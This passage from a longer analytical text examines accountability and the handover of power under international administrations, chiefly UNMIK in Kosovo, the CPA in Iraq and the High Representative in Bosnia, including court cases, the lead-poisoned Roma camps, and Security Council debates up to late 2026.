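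This reasoning did not help people he had dismissed. In July 2006, after two of them complained, the same court decided that Bosnia had to secure them an effective remedy. In March 2007, High Representative Christian Schwarz-Schilling responded by ordering that nobody could bring proceedings over a High Representative's decisions in any Bosnian court without the High Representative's consent. He added that he would treat any attempt to set up a domestic review as an attack on the peace agreement.

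### The European Court of Human Rights

The complainants' obvious next step was the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN has not joined, so they had to argue that a particular state was responsible.

In March 2000 a group of boys in Mitrovica were playing with unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One went off, killing twelve-year-old Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother Bekim. Their father filed a complaint against France, whose troops controlled the area. He said the troops had known about the bomblets but had not marked or cleared them. Another man, Ruzhdi Saramati, filed a complaint against France and Norway because KFOR commanders from those countries had detained him for about six months without a judge's order.

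In May 2007, the court threw out both complaints in *Behrami and Saramati*. It held that clearing mines was the job of UNMIK, which was part of the UN. Detention was the job of KFOR, which NATO commanded, but the Security Council had delegated that power to KFOR and kept "ultimate authority and control", so the detention also counted as an act of the UN. The court had no jurisdiction over the UN. It added that reviewing what states did for such missions would interfere with the UN's work for peace.

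The court's reasoning is weak on KFOR because the Council gave KFOR's commanders no day-to-day orders and played no part in deciding whom they detained. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, was then drafting a different test, under which responsibility depends on who has effective control over the particular act. Under that test, France and Norway would at least have had a case to answer. The court moved towards this view in *Al-Jedda* (2011), when it held Britain responsible for interning a man in Iraq despite a Council resolution authorising the force there. The new test would not have helped the Behrami family if mine clearance really was UNMIK's responsibility.

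In October 2007, in *Berić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the court applied the reasoning of *Behrami* to complaints from 26 people whom the High Representative had dismissed in 2004. It held that Bosnia was not responsible for his acts because he had used authority delegated by the Security Council. This left the applicants with no court, at home or abroad, to hear their case.

### Kosovo's Ombudsperson and the advisory panel

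UNMIK did set up bodies to hear complaints against itself. The first was the Ombudsperson, an independent official. UNMIK created the post through *Regulation No. 2000/38* (2000), seven weeks before Kouchner signed the immunity regulation. According to UNMIK's *Ombudsperson Institution Helps to Ensure Protection of Human Rights*, the mandate covered abuses by both UNMIK and Kosovo's own institutions.

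The first Ombudsperson, the Polish lawyer Marek Antoni Nowicki, devoted his first special report, in April 2001, to the immunity regulation and found it incompatible with international human rights standards. He argued that immunity exists to protect an organisation from the government of the country it works in, and that UNMIK did not need this protection because it was itself the government. He could only make recommendations, and UNMIK did not change the regulation. In February 2006, two months after he left office, UNMIK removed itself from the Ombudsperson's jurisdiction.

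Its replacement was the Human Rights Advisory Panel, made up of three foreign jurists. UNMIK created it in March 2006, but it did not start work until November 2007, a few months before Kosovo declared independence. It received more than 500 complaints, many from relatives of people who had disappeared or died in 1999 and 2000 and whose cases UNMIK's police had barely investigated. The panel could find UNMIK responsible for a violation and make recommendations to UNMIK's head, but its *Annual Report 2010* explains that the panel was not a court and could not order compensation.

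The mission sometimes resisted even this. In 2009 the panel planned a public hearing on the two deaths at the Pristina demonstration. That October UNMIK issued a direction that barred the panel from accepting new complaints after March 2010 and required it to reject any complaint that the UN's internal claims procedure might deal with. According to the Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2009*, the direction "significantly limited" the panel's role, although UNMIK described it as a mere interpretation of existing rules.

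### The lead-contaminated camps

The direction halted the panel's best-known case for two years. In June 1999 ethnic Albanians who regarded the Roma of Mitrovica as Serb collaborators destroyed their neighbourhood, home to about 8,000 people. The UN housed around 600 of them, including members of the related Ashkali and Egyptian communities, in camps beside the Trepča smelter and its waste heaps. *From Discrimination to Accountability* (Berisha and Lindstrom, 2024) describes what followed. The camps were supposed to last 45 to 90 days. Scientists had documented lead pollution from the smelter since the 1970s. UNMIK closed the smelter because of the pollution in August 2000, but left the families in the camps.

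An internal UNMIK report recommended testing the residents regularly, treating children and pregnant women, and moving everyone somewhere safer. It also warned that UNMIK could not afford all of this. The mission apparently did nothing further for three years and did not share the important findings with the residents. Yet according to a UN expert's findings, reported by Euronews (2019), it knew enough to start protecting its own peacekeepers in 2000, six years before it did much for the families.

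In 2004 a four-year-old girl in one of the camps died. The World Health Organization then tested the residents and the ground. Most of the children had dangerously high levels of lead in their blood, and 80% of the soil was unsafe. The organisation told UNMIK to evacuate children and pregnant women immediately. UNMIK instead began planning to rebuild the old neighbourhood and in 2006 moved many of the families to a former KFOR barracks, which was cleaner but also close to the waste. The barracks camp did not close until 2012.

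The families asked the UN for compensation in 2006, and 138 of them complained to the panel in 2008. Four said that relatives had died of lead poisoning. The panel accepted the case in 2009 but had to drop it in 2010, because UNMIK's new direction required it to wait until the compensation claims were resolved. The UN rejected those claims in 2011. It pays only claims "of a private law character", such as for a traffic accident, and its lawyers considered that the families' claims amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. Under that reasoning, people could claim less for harm UNMIK caused as their government than for a traffic accident caused by one of its drivers.

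The panel reopened the case in 2012 and adopted its opinion in February 2016. It found that UNMIK had violated the complainants' rights to life, health and housing, subjected them to inhuman and degrading treatment, and discriminated against them as Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians by failing to move them (Human Rights Advisory Panel, 2016). The damage to the children born or raised in the camps was irreversible. The panel recommended that UNMIK publicly acknowledge its failure, apologise and take steps to pay adequate compensation.

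UNMIK's head, Zahir Tanin, responded in April with "regret regarding the adverse health conditions" in the camps. UNMIK also pointed out that the panel was an advisory body, not a tribunal (UNMIK, 2016). Tanin referred the question of compensation to UN headquarters in New York. In May 2017, Secretary-General António Guterres expressed "profound regret" and announced a voluntary trust fund for health, infrastructure and economic projects in the affected communities (United Nations, *Secretary-General to Establish Trust Fund for Displaced Roma, Askhali, Egpytian Communities*). A UN spokesperson told Prishtina Insight that the target was about $5 million and that community projects would help people more broadly.

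A wider scheme had some merit, since several hundred people had lived in the camps and only 138 had complained. But a clinic that anyone can use does not compensate a particular child for brain damage, as Human Rights Watch objected in *UN Compensate Kosovo Lead Poisoning Victims* (2017). The UN could have offered both a wider scheme and individual compensation.

The argument soon lost its practical importance because the fund never started work. As of March 2019, governments had not contributed to it, the Associated Press (2019) reported. That month Baskut Tuncak, the UN's independent expert on toxic substances, called for individual compensation and a public apology. The fund was still largely empty in 2024, according to a letter published by the Society for Threatened Peoples, a German campaign group. In April 2025 the group was still asking the UN to take responsibility (*Roma in Kosovo*,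 2025). The panel had closed in 2016, after judging the whole process a failure in its final report.

### The audit of Iraq's oil money

Order 17 also protected the CPA's funds, and much of the money the CPA spent belonged to Iraq. The CPA spent or committed about $20 billion from Iraq's oil fund in fourteen months. An international board was supposed to monitor the spending, but its auditors started work only a few months before the CPA closed.

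The best-known audit came from Stuart Bowen, the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, who reported in January 2005 that the CPA had lacked adequate controls over $8.8 billion it had passed to Iraqi ministries. At one ministry, auditors could confirm only 602 of the 8,206 guards on the payroll.

Bremer replied that Bowen had ignored wartime conditions. Iraq had almost no working banks or payroll systems, and millions of families depended on state salaries. He said people would have died if the CPA had held back the money until the ministries met Western accounting standards. He also argued that the CPA was right to make Iraqi ministries responsible for their own budgets as soon as possible.

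He was partly right, because Bowen had found missing controls but had not shown that anyone stole the $8.8 billion. Letting Iraqi officials handle Iraqi money also fits what critics of capacity substitution ask for. But the CPA could have given the ministries their budgets and still checked the payrolls, since counting guards does not require Western accounting.

Americans also had trouble holding the CPA to account, because its legal status was uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)* found it unclear whether the CPA had been a US federal agency. In 2006 a jury in Virginia ordered Custer Battles, an American security contractor, to pay about $10 million for defrauding the CPA. The judge set the verdict aside because he was not convinced that a false bill sent to the CPA was a false bill to the United States. An appeals court overruled him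 in 2009, five years after the CPA had closed.

### The expulsions of December 2026

Kosovo and the UN were still arguing over Regulation 2000/47 more than 26 years after Kouchner signed it. On 2 December 2026 Kosovo declared two UNMIK officials and a Russian diplomat *personae non gratae*, or unwelcome foreigners, and gave them 48 hours to leave. Foreign Minister Glauk Konjufca said there was "concrete evidence" that they had undermined Kosovo's security and constitutional order. The UN learned of the decision from social media. Its spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, replied that such a declaration "is not applicable" to UN personnel and that UNMIK's regulation on immunities did not provide for it, according to ABC News' *UN expresses concern as Kosovo expels two of its officials* (2026).

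One of the two expelled UN officials ran UNMIK's office in Mitrovica and the other was a legal expert. The Kosovar newspaper *Koha Ditore*, citing security sources, reported that they had been in contact with Russian and Serbian officials, including senior Russian intelligence officers (relayed in Ancsy, *Két ENSZ-tisztviselőt és az orosz képviselet egyik munkatársát utasították ki Koszovóból*, 2026). Kosovo had not published details of the alleged activities (Federalna, *Kosovo protjerao tri zvaničnika UNMIK-a i Ruske kancelarije*, 2026). It had made similar declarations against Russian employees of the UN in 2019 and 2021, and the UN gave the same answer then.

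The UN reasons that states expel each other's diplomats, whereas UN staff represent no state and work for the Secretary-General. Regulation 2000/47 forbids arrest and detention but does not mention expulsion, and the UN takes this omission to mean that Kosovo has no power to expel UN staff. Kosovo can answer that a foreign administrator wrote the regulation for a territory he governed, and that Kosovo now has its own government.

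Immunity is easier to defend here than it was in 2000, because UNMIK no longer governs, and Kosovo's government controls the police and wants the mission closed. If that government can remove UN officials on evidence it keeps secret, it could also remove those whose reports it dislikes, which is what immunity was originally meant to prevent.

### The case for immunity, and the alternatives

UNMIK's defenders had good reasons to keep foreign staff out of local courts, even while UNMIK governed Kosovo. A foreign policeman who arrested an Albanian commander might have been brought before a biased or frightened local judge, and few governments would send soldiers if they could face the same risk.

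Staff can still face trial at home. In 2003 a German court imprisoned Joe Trutschler, who had worked for UNMIK's reconstruction arm, for diverting more than $4 million from Kosovo's electricity company. But whether they are tried depends on the home country, as the Pristina and Nisour Square shootings showed, and a conviction abroad does not by itself get a victim's medical bills paid.

These arguments justify immunity for individuals much better than immunity for the institution. The UN could compensate a poisoned family without exposing anyone to arrest, so a soldier's fear of a hostile judge is no reason to refuse.

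In 2004 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, recommended a human rights court for Kosovo, an advisory panel to serve until the court was set up, and a separate board to review KFOR's detentions. UNMIK created the panel, but nobody set up the court or the board. In 2005 the commission proposed that independent lawyers review the High Representative's decisions against individuals, but that did not happen either. The EU mission that took over some of UNMIK's work in 2008 got its own human rights review panel, which, like UNMIK's, could not award compensation.

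UNMIK did allow lawsuits in one area. In 2002 it created an agency to manage and privatise Kosovo's state-owned companies. It also created a special chamber of the Supreme Court, with a majority of foreign judges, where people could sue the agency. Investors would probably not have bought the companies if no court could settle who owned them. UNMIK could have let a similar chamber hear claims against the mission itself. Foreign judges would have addressed the worry about local bias, and the mission's budget could have included a compensation fund. None of the four main administrations let an independent court order it to compensate the people it governed for harm it had done as their government.

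## Transfer in stages: the UN mission in Kosovo

UNMIK never let the people of Kosovo sue it, but it gave their politicians most of the work of government through staged transfer. In a staged transfer, an administrator hands powers to local bodies one field at a time and keeps the rest, known as reserved powers. Administrators usually hand over schools and clinics early, and police, courts and foreign relations late.

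Transferring power in stages lets new ministers learn on tasks where a mistake does limited damage, and lets the administrator slow down if something goes wrong. But the easy fields go first, so those left after each transfer are harder to hand over. In Kosovo, the last powers left to transfer amounted almost to statehood.

### The joint departments of 2000

UNMIK had local rivals from the start. Hashim Thaçi, the political leader of the Kosovo Liberation Army, headed a self-declared government whose supporters had taken over town halls in the summer of 1999. Ibrahim Rugova, who had led the Albanians' peaceful resistance in the 1990s, still called himself president. In December 1999 Kouchner persuaded both men and a third Albanian leader to dissolve their institutions and join a shared administration.

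The new structure had twenty departments, each headed jointly by a Kosovar and an UNMIK official. Above them, a council of four Kosovars and four UNMIK officials recommended policies to Kouchner, who made the final decisions. Serb leaders stayed away at first and then sent an observer. The arrangement gave Kosovars experience of running departments but also brought armed competitors into a structure that UNMIK controlled. Kouchner gave up little legal power, since the rival governments had exercised theirs without his permission.

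Local government came next. UNMIK (2000) described elected municipal assemblies as "a step in the progressive transfer of administrative responsibilities" in the August 2000 regulation that set them up. Rugova's party easily won the elections that October. Most Serbs boycotted them, so Kouchner appointed representatives for the Serb-majority municipalities.

### The Constitutional Framework of 2001

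Kouchner's successor, the former Danish defence minister Hans Hækkerup, signed UNMIK's *Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government in Kosovo* on 15 May 2001. In his foreword he called it "undoubtedly the most important regulation" of the mission's first two years. Kosovar and foreign lawyers had drafted it together. The Albanian drafters wanted a referendum on independence, but UNMIK refused.

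The Framework created an Assembly of 120 members, a president and a government. Voters filled 100 seats in the ordinary way. The other 20 belonged to minorities, ten of them to Serbs. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2001/19* (2001) then set out the executive branch that replaced the joint departments. The Framework divided the work of government like this:

| Field | Passed to the elected institutions | Kept by UNMIK |
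|---|---|---|
| Money | Economic policy and preparing the budget | Final approval of the budget, monetary policy |
| Services | Education, health, welfare, transport, agriculture | Regulation of railways and civil aviation |
| Law and order | Some administrative support for the courts | Police, prisons, appointing and dismissing judges |
| Outside world | Trade and investment policy | Agreements with other states, control of the borders |
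| Property | Planning and environmental protection | State-owned land and companies |
| Minorities | A duty to respect their rights | Power to intervene on their behalf and to dissolve the Assembly |

The head of UNMIK also had to sign every law before it took effect, and kept a general power to overrule anything that conflicted with Resolution 1244. *Constitution Without a State?* (2004) describes UNMIK as delegating important parts of its responsibilities, which normally means that it could take them back.

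IFES, an American organisation that supports elections, told Kosovars in a plain-language guide to the Framework that UNMIK would gradually "take a back seat". But UNMIK could still overrule their new Assembly. In May 2002, the Assembly passed a resolution rejecting a border agreement between Yugoslavia and Macedonia. Michael Steiner, the German diplomat who then headed UNMIK, immediately declared the resolution void because borders were a reserved matter.

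Steiner and his successor, the former Finnish prime minister Harri Holkeri, transferred almost all the non-reserved powers by the end of 2003. Kosovo's ministers then ran the schools and hospitals, but they had no say over the police and could not sign a treaty. Voters angry about crime or unemployment could not easily tell whether the UN mission or Kosovo's government was responsible, and each had an incentive to blame the other.

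### Why the last stage stalled

In 1999, Security Council Resolution 1244 gave UNMIK the job of overseeing a final stage, in which the provisional institutions would transfer authority to ones "established under a political settlement". The mission could therefore complete the earlier stages by itself, but the last one required a settlement.

UNMIK could not give up its remaining powers without taking a side on whether Kosovo should be independent. Giving control of borders, defence and foreign relations to the government in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, would have made Kosovo independent in all but name. Giving it to Belgrade would have restored Serbian rule over a population that had fought a war to escape it. UNMIK could leave the question open only by keeping the powers. The Council's members disagreed on the answer, with Russia and China supporting Serbia's claim while the United States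 and most of its allies moved towards supporting independence.

From 2002, UNMIK postponed talks on Kosovo's future under a policy called "standards before status", which required Kosovo's institutions to meet a list of conditions first. The delay became harder to defend after riots broke out across Kosovo in March 2004.

### The riots of March 2004

On 16 March three Albanian boys drowned in the Ibar river. Albanian-language media reported that Serbs had chased them into the water, a claim UN investigators could not confirm. Over the next two days about 50,000 people took part in riots across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, eleven Albanians and eight Serbs. Rioters burned more than 500 homes and about 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries, and about 4,000 people fled, most of them Serbs, Roma and Ashkali. Crowds also attacked UN offices and vehicles.

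UNMIK held every reserved power on the list that week, including command of the police, and KFOR had more than 17,000 troops. They still failed many of the people UNMIK had kept those powers to protect. Some KFOR units stayed in their bases while houses burned nearby.

Kofi Annan asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the mission's policy. Eide recommended giving Kosovo's institutions more responsibility and preparing for talks on status, because he thought frustration with the stalemate had helped cause the violence. In a second review in 2005, he found that the institutions had made uneven progress, particularly on minority rights, but advised the UN to start the talks anyway.

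Critics said that this rewarded the rioters. They had a point, since the process moved faster after the violence than before. In December 2005 UNMIK agreed to create local ministries of justice and the interior, a first step towards transferring the powers it had been most reluctant to give up. But waiting another few years would also have rewarded those who benefited from having no decision. Eide argued that the delay was itself dangerous, and the riots were strong evidence for that.

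### The Ahtisaari plan

Annan appointed Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, to lead the status talks. They began in Vienna in early 2006 but failed to settle Kosovo's status, because Serbia offered wide autonomy and Kosovo's Albanian leaders insisted on independence. In March 2007 Ahtisaari told the Security Council that more talks would not help and recommended independence under international supervision.

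Under his plan, Kosovo's own government would take over most of UNMIK's remaining work. An EU mission would help with police and courts, and NATO's troops would stay. An International Civilian Representative could annul laws and remove officials who broke the terms of the settlement. Serbs would get guaranteed seats in the Assembly, protected zones around their monasteries, and new municipalities with control over local schools and health care. UNMIK would hand over its authority and close after a 120-day transition.

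Russia would not allow a resolution that Serbia rejected. Western governments circulated several drafts and gave up in July 2007 without putting any to a vote. A last round of talks, led by the EU, the United States and Russia, failed in December. The UN mission stayed open even though the UN's own envoy had recommended closing it and the Secretary-General had endorsed his recommendation.

### Independence and its supervisors

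Kosovo's leaders acted without the Council. On 17 February 2008 all 109 Assembly members present voted for a declaration of independence that also accepted Ahtisaari's plan. The Serb members stayed away. Serbia demanded that Joachim Rücker, UNMIK's head, annul the declaration, as Steiner had annulled the far less important resolution on the border, but Rücker did nothing.

A reserved power is only useful if the holder is willing to use it. If Rücker had annulled the declaration, he would have set the UN against nearly all of Kosovo's Albanians and several of the governments whose soldiers protected his staff. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled by ten votes to four that the declaration did not violate international law. The judges took the UN's silence as a sign that the people who issued it had not been acting as one of UNMIK's provisional institutions.

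The Council would not supervise Kosovo's independence, so a group of states that favoured independence did. They appointed the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith as International Civilian Representative and gave him the powers set out in Ahtisaari's plan. In September 2012, four and a half years after the declaration, they decided that Kosovo had done enough for supervision to end, and closed his office. Kosovo had written the required protections into its constitution and laws, although its government still had little control over the Serb-majority north.

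### How UNMIK lost its governing role

Kosovo's constitution took effect on 15 June 2008 and gave UNMIK no part in government. The Assembly stopped sending laws to the mission for signature. The Security Council could not agree to close UNMIK or to enforce its authority, so Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced that he would "reconfigure" it. UNMIK reduced its staff, and an EU mission took over much of its police and court work that December. Five EU members did not recognise Kosovo, so the EU mission agreed to work under Resolution 1244 and take no position on independence.

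UNMIK legally kept all the authority that Kouchner had claimed in 1999, but it could no longer make anyone obey a regulation. Public services continued through the change, which is some evidence for staged transfer. By 2008 Kosovars had been running ministries for six years, so they did not have to build a government while declaring independence. However, foreign troops and EU judges stayed, and Kosovo might have had more trouble without them.

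### What the mission does today

Peter Due has headed UNMIK since January 2026. He said in his *Security Council Briefing on UNMIK* (2026) that he had also served in Pristina in 1999 and 2000, when the mission governed Kosovo. UNMIK now does much smaller jobs, many of which exist because some countries and organisations do not recognise Kosovo.

Certifying documents is the clearest example. A pension office in a country that does not recognise Kosovo may refuse a certificate from its government but accept one that UNMIK has certified. In the six months to mid-March 2026 the mission processed 2,087 documents, or about 80 a week, according to the United Nations (2026). More than half were marriage, birth and death certificates, 820 concerned pensions and 82 were diplomas. UNMIK also acts as a channel to Interpol, the international police organisation, which Kosovo has not been able to join.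 It facilitated 44 extradition requests and 162 Red Notices, which are Interpol's requests to find and provisionally arrest a suspect.

The rest of UNMIK's work is closer to that of a charity or a human rights office. It supported free legal help for 67 people over the same period. Its community centre in Pristina hosted 52 events for more than 2,700 participants, and the mission helped develop a hiking trail between a Serb village and an Albanian one.

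The mission has shrunk with its role, from almost 5,000 civilian staff in 2001–02 to roughly 350 by the mid-2020s. The United Nations proposed a budget of $46 million for the year to June 2026, about an eighth of what UNMIK spent in 2001–02, before adjusting for inflation. More cuts followed because the UN was short of cash. By April 2026 UNMIK had cut almost 30% of its filled posts, according to Citizen Portal's *UN mission implements contingency plan, cutting nearly 30% of encumbered posts* (2026). A staffing review also recommended an 8.6% budget cut, which the UK government supported in *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements* (2026).

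### The Security Council session of October 2026

The Council last debated the mission on 20 October 2026. Tammy Bruce, the deputy American ambassador, asked it to close UNMIK. She argued that nobody could pretend the mission had a considerable role in governing Kosovo, and that KFOR, the EU, other UN agencies and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could take over its remaining tasks. Zëri's *SHBA-ja godet fort në OKB* (2026) reports that she also thought keeping a mission open after its work was done might harm vulnerable groups. *Misiju UNMIK-a zatvoriti!* (2026) reports that she said the UN could use the money better elsewhere.

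The United States had already taken this position during Kosovo's tariff dispute with Serbia, which began in 2018. In a statement published by UNMIK, it asked for "a clear path to phase out UNMIK" and for the UN's ordinary country team to take over the mission's activities.

Russia wanted a stronger mission, according to *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026). Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Serbs faced attacks and rights violations, and he objected to KFOR's plans to adjust its troop levels. China asked the Council to support UNMIK's continued work. France did too, although it recognises Kosovo, while Britain wanted a strategic review of the mission's role, tasks and funding, Sufaj reports. Three of the five permanent members therefore wanted UNMIK to continue, and only one asked for it to close.

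Due told the Council that tensions had risen over the previous six months, according to *Šef UNMIK* (2026). Supporters of the mission could take this as a reason to keep it, and opponents as a sign that it was not achieving much.

Zëri's *Seanca e Këshillit të Sigurimit për Kosovën* (2026) reports that Kosovo's foreign minister, Glauk Konjufca, called UNMIK's latest report selective and said that some of the incidents in it came from Serbian propaganda. He defended his government's closure of Serbian-run institutions in the north and pointed to the new offices it had opened there for pensions, land records and other services. In April, according to Kosovo Online's *Konjufca*, he had proposed replacing the mission with an office to work on Kosovo's admission to the UN. ABC News reported that his government declared two of the mission's officials unwelcome on 2 December and that the UN rejected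 the order.

Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, told the October session that Serbs in northern Kosovo were living under pressure. The Serbian news agency Tanjug (2026) reported that in April he had called UNMIK "indispensable" and asked for a stronger mission, because its mandate under Resolution 1244 "has not been fully implemented". Keeping the mission open also helps Serbia's claim to Kosovo, because the mission's legal basis treats the territory's status as unsettled.

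### Did the mission resist handing over power?

Critics sometimes describe UNMIK as unwilling to give up power, and its officials did have well-paid jobs and immunity to lose. UNMIK kept control of railways and state-owned companies for years after Kosovars were running schools and hospitals. After 2008 it also took on new work that nobody had imagined in 1999, such as the hiking trail.

Self-interest can explain some of the delay before 2008, but it doesn't explain well why UNMIK still exists. The mission has no power to close itself. It gave up control of education and health within three years, the UN's envoy recommended closing it, and Ban cut its staff from thousands to hundreds without an order from the Council.

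Disagreement among outside powers explains much more. Two international bodies were supervising Kosovo between 2008 and 2012. The states overseeing Feith's office agreed on independence and closed it. UNMIK, whose mandate continues unless the Security Council ends it, stayed in place under a divided Council. The comparison is imperfect because Feith's supporters could close his office knowing that other foreign missions would remain. Russia is also not the only obstacle to closing UNMIK, since France has supported its continuation too.

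Concern for minorities is a better argument for keeping UNMIK than its critics usually admit. In January 2026 an Albanian man shot two Serbs and an Albanian lawyer who were speaking Serbian in a bar. The United Nations reported that only 26 displaced people from minority communities returned voluntarily in the six months to March, although tens of thousands across the region still had needs arising from their displacement. Kosovo's election commission twice refused to certify the main Serb party for the December 2025 elections.

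But a Kosovar appeals panel ordered the commission to let the party run. Kosovo's Constitutional Court also upheld a Serb businessman's right to use his own language in court and found that the Assembly had broken the rules in choosing its Serb deputy president. UNMIK can report on such cases, which may make a government more careful, but it cannot decide them. UNMIK also no longer has its own police force, so the Kosovo police and KFOR would have to stop any riots like those of March 2004.

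## Supervision without an end date: the High Representative in Bosnia

The High Representative in Bosnia began with almost no power, unlike UNMIK, which began with full power over Kosovo and lost it. Two years after the post was created, its holder was making laws and dismissing elected officials, although the peace agreement that created it had not changed.

### From coordinator to lawmaker

Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement made the High Representative a mediator and gave him no authority over NATO's troops. The first High Representative, former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, could do little when wartime leaders blocked the return of refugees. Two years after the war, Bosnia still had no common passport, currency, flag or number plates, according to Szewczyk's *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010), a paper for the EU's Institute for Security Studies.

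The High Representative answers to the Peace Implementation Council, an informal group of 55 states and organisations. The Dayton agreement does not mention the Council (Pepić 2025, *Bonn Voyage*). Its Steering Board, a smaller group that includes the United States and the main European governments, gives political guidance. Russia stopped attending the Board in 2021. Supervision was loose in the early years. According to *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin 2003), the High Representative's office chaired the Council and normally drafted its report.

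In May 1997 the Council authorised the OHR to stop broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeeping troops seized the transmitters of Bosnian Serb television, and the OHR demanded that the station's entire management board resign. Knaus and Martin think the surprising success of this operation led the Council to grant the OHR much wider powers.

Carlos Westendorp, the Spanish diplomat who succeeded Bildt that June, wanted those powers. *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority* quotes him saying that Annex 10 "even gives me the possibility to interpret my own authorities and powers". At the Council's conference in Bonn in December, he demanded a stronger reading of Article V, the clause on final authority, according to OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997).

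Annex 10 had asked the High Representative to "facilitate" the resolution of difficulties, as he judged necessary. The Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Bonn Conclusions* repeat this language but insert the phrase "by making binding decisions". He could now decide:

- when and where Bosnia's common institutions met, and who chaired them;
- interim measures where Bosnian politicians could not agree, which would apply until the country's Presidency or Council of Ministers adopted its own decision consistent with the peace agreement;
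- other measures to carry out the agreement, including action against officials who missed meetings without good cause or whom he found in breach of it.

Lawyers still argue about whether the Council could legally do this. Supporters say it merely recognised an authority already contained in Article V. But a year later the Council referred to powers "given to the High Representative" at Bonn. New Eastern Europe (2025) treats this wording as an admission that the powers did not come from Dayton. Westendorp later conceded that his method was "not very legal", a remark quoted in BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), an advocacy paper.

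Szewczyk writes that the UN Security Council endorsed the powers in a Chapter VII resolution in June 1998. Pepić objects that the Council only "welcomed" or "reaffirmed" the Bonn conclusions, which is weaker than authorising them. Pepić's reading of the wording is more convincing, but the distinction mattered little for years because Bosnian officials routinely obeyed.

The Croatian news agency Hina reported that the Bonn conference set deadlines for Bosnia's leaders and that Westendorp was to decide for them if they failed to agree. They had until 15 December to pass a citizenship law, and Westendorp imposed one on 16 December. He then imposed a flag in February 1998 and banknote designs in March.

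On 4 March 1998 Westendorp dismissed an official for the first time, the Croat mayor of Stolac, who in his view had been obstructing the return of Bosniak refugees. The mayor blamed the Bosniaks but resigned immediately, and his party appointed a new mayor the next day. "We don't know what we can't do," one of Westendorp's aides said that winter.

### Nearly a thousand decisions

Szewczyk counted 895 decisions under the Bonn powers from December 1997 to 2009:

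| Period | All decisions | Removals and suspensions from office | Decisions on people indicted for war crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 1999–2001 | 230 | 74 | 0 |
| 2002–2005 | 498 | 68 | 104 |
| 2006–2009 | 137 | 35 | 7 |
| **Total** | **895** | **183** | **111** |

The busiest period largely coincides with the term of Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who was High Representative from May 2002 to January 2006.

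The figures for removals are too low, at least for 2004. On 30 June 2004 Ashdown dismissed 60 elected politicians, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, mainly over Republika Srpska's failure to arrest war crimes suspects. Szewczyk counts only six removals for the whole year but 85 decisions on war crimes, so he evidently classed most of the dismissals as war crimes decisions. Some of those dismissed that year later brought the *Berić* case and lost.

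By November 2025 the total had reached almost 1,000 decisions, according to Pepić. If the two counts are comparable, High Representatives made about a hundred decisions in the sixteen years after 2009, fewer than Ashdown made in 2004.

### The "European Raj"

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin ran the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo. In 2003 they compared Ashdown's rule with the British Raj, the colonial government of India. They wrote that foreign officials in Sarajevo, like the liberal reformers of the East India Company, believed they understood the people's interests better than the people did.

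They begin by arguing that the High Representative's power had no limits. He could interpret his own mandate, and no independent body heard appeals. Since nobody had defined what counted as an emergency, the reasons for intervening kept changing, and his powers grew with each new one. The first reason was armed men who terrorised returning refugees. Later it was the nationalist parties, and once they had lost power it was corruption and inefficient tax collection.

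Knaus and Martin describe a strange dismissal in 1999. Westendorp's successor, the Austrian diplomat Wolfgang Petritsch, removed Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar. Croat extremists had beaten Marčeta for campaigning for refugees to return. Officials praised his contribution but said that the attack and continuing threats prevented him from doing his job.

The OHR went further with judges. In 2000 it had set up a system for investigating complaints, which led to the dismissal of only six judges and prosecutors across the country. It then made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including those it had promised life tenure. The Council of Europe protested that this was disciplinary action without the usual safeguards.

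Local politicians adapted to the High Representative's powers by leaving hard decisions to him. A coalition of moderate parties won the election of November 2000, and Petritsch imposed ten laws the day after the vote. Key parties in the coalition then told the OHR that they would form a government only if it took charge of some of the most controversial policies. Knaus and Martin call this free-riding. Petritsch had admitted that year that his powers had produced "a certain culture of dependency", in a reply that Gilbert quotes in *Limits of Foreign Authority*.

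An example with invented numbers shows how a politician could gain by refusing to compromise, a mechanism Knaus and Martin do not spell out. Two party leaders are negotiating over a law that is worth 3 points to each of them. Each would lose 2 points with their own voters by signing a compromise, leaving a gain of 1. If they refuse and no law is imposed, both get 0, so they would have done better to sign. But if they refuse and the High Representative imposes the law, both get 3 and can also denounce him. Refusing is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of an imposition is more than one in three.

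Ashdown expected the threat of imposition to push politicians to pass reforms themselves. "The less you reform, the more I will have to," he told Bosnia's new parliament in December 2002. The threat would worry politicians who disliked his version of a law more than they disliked signing their own, but not those who wanted the law and only feared being blamed for it.

In this example, the dependency argument fails if each leader loses 4 points by signing. They will then refuse even when nobody would impose the law, so abolishing the Bonn powers would leave the country without it.

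Knaus and Martin's remedy drew on the Roman republic, which gave its dictators emergency powers for at most six months. They wanted verifiable conditions for using the Bonn powers, an independent commission to review every dismissal and imposed law, and public hearings in Bosnia on whether to abolish the powers.

### What the imposed measures built

Ashdown's spokesman, Braithwaite, called the comparison with India "preposterous". In his reply, *Letter to the Guardian*, he pointed out that many Bosnians had pleaded for foreign intervention during the war and had criticised outsiders for doing too little.

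The best defence of the High Representative's power to impose laws is their lasting results. Bosnians still use the currency and carry the passports introduced by the first imposed laws. Common number plates no longer showed which part of the country a driver came from, so people could cross the old front lines more safely. High Representatives also rewrote the property laws that kept refugees out of their homes, and by 2006 local authorities had ruled on more than 90% of some 200,000 claims. Imposed laws also created the border police and the state court.

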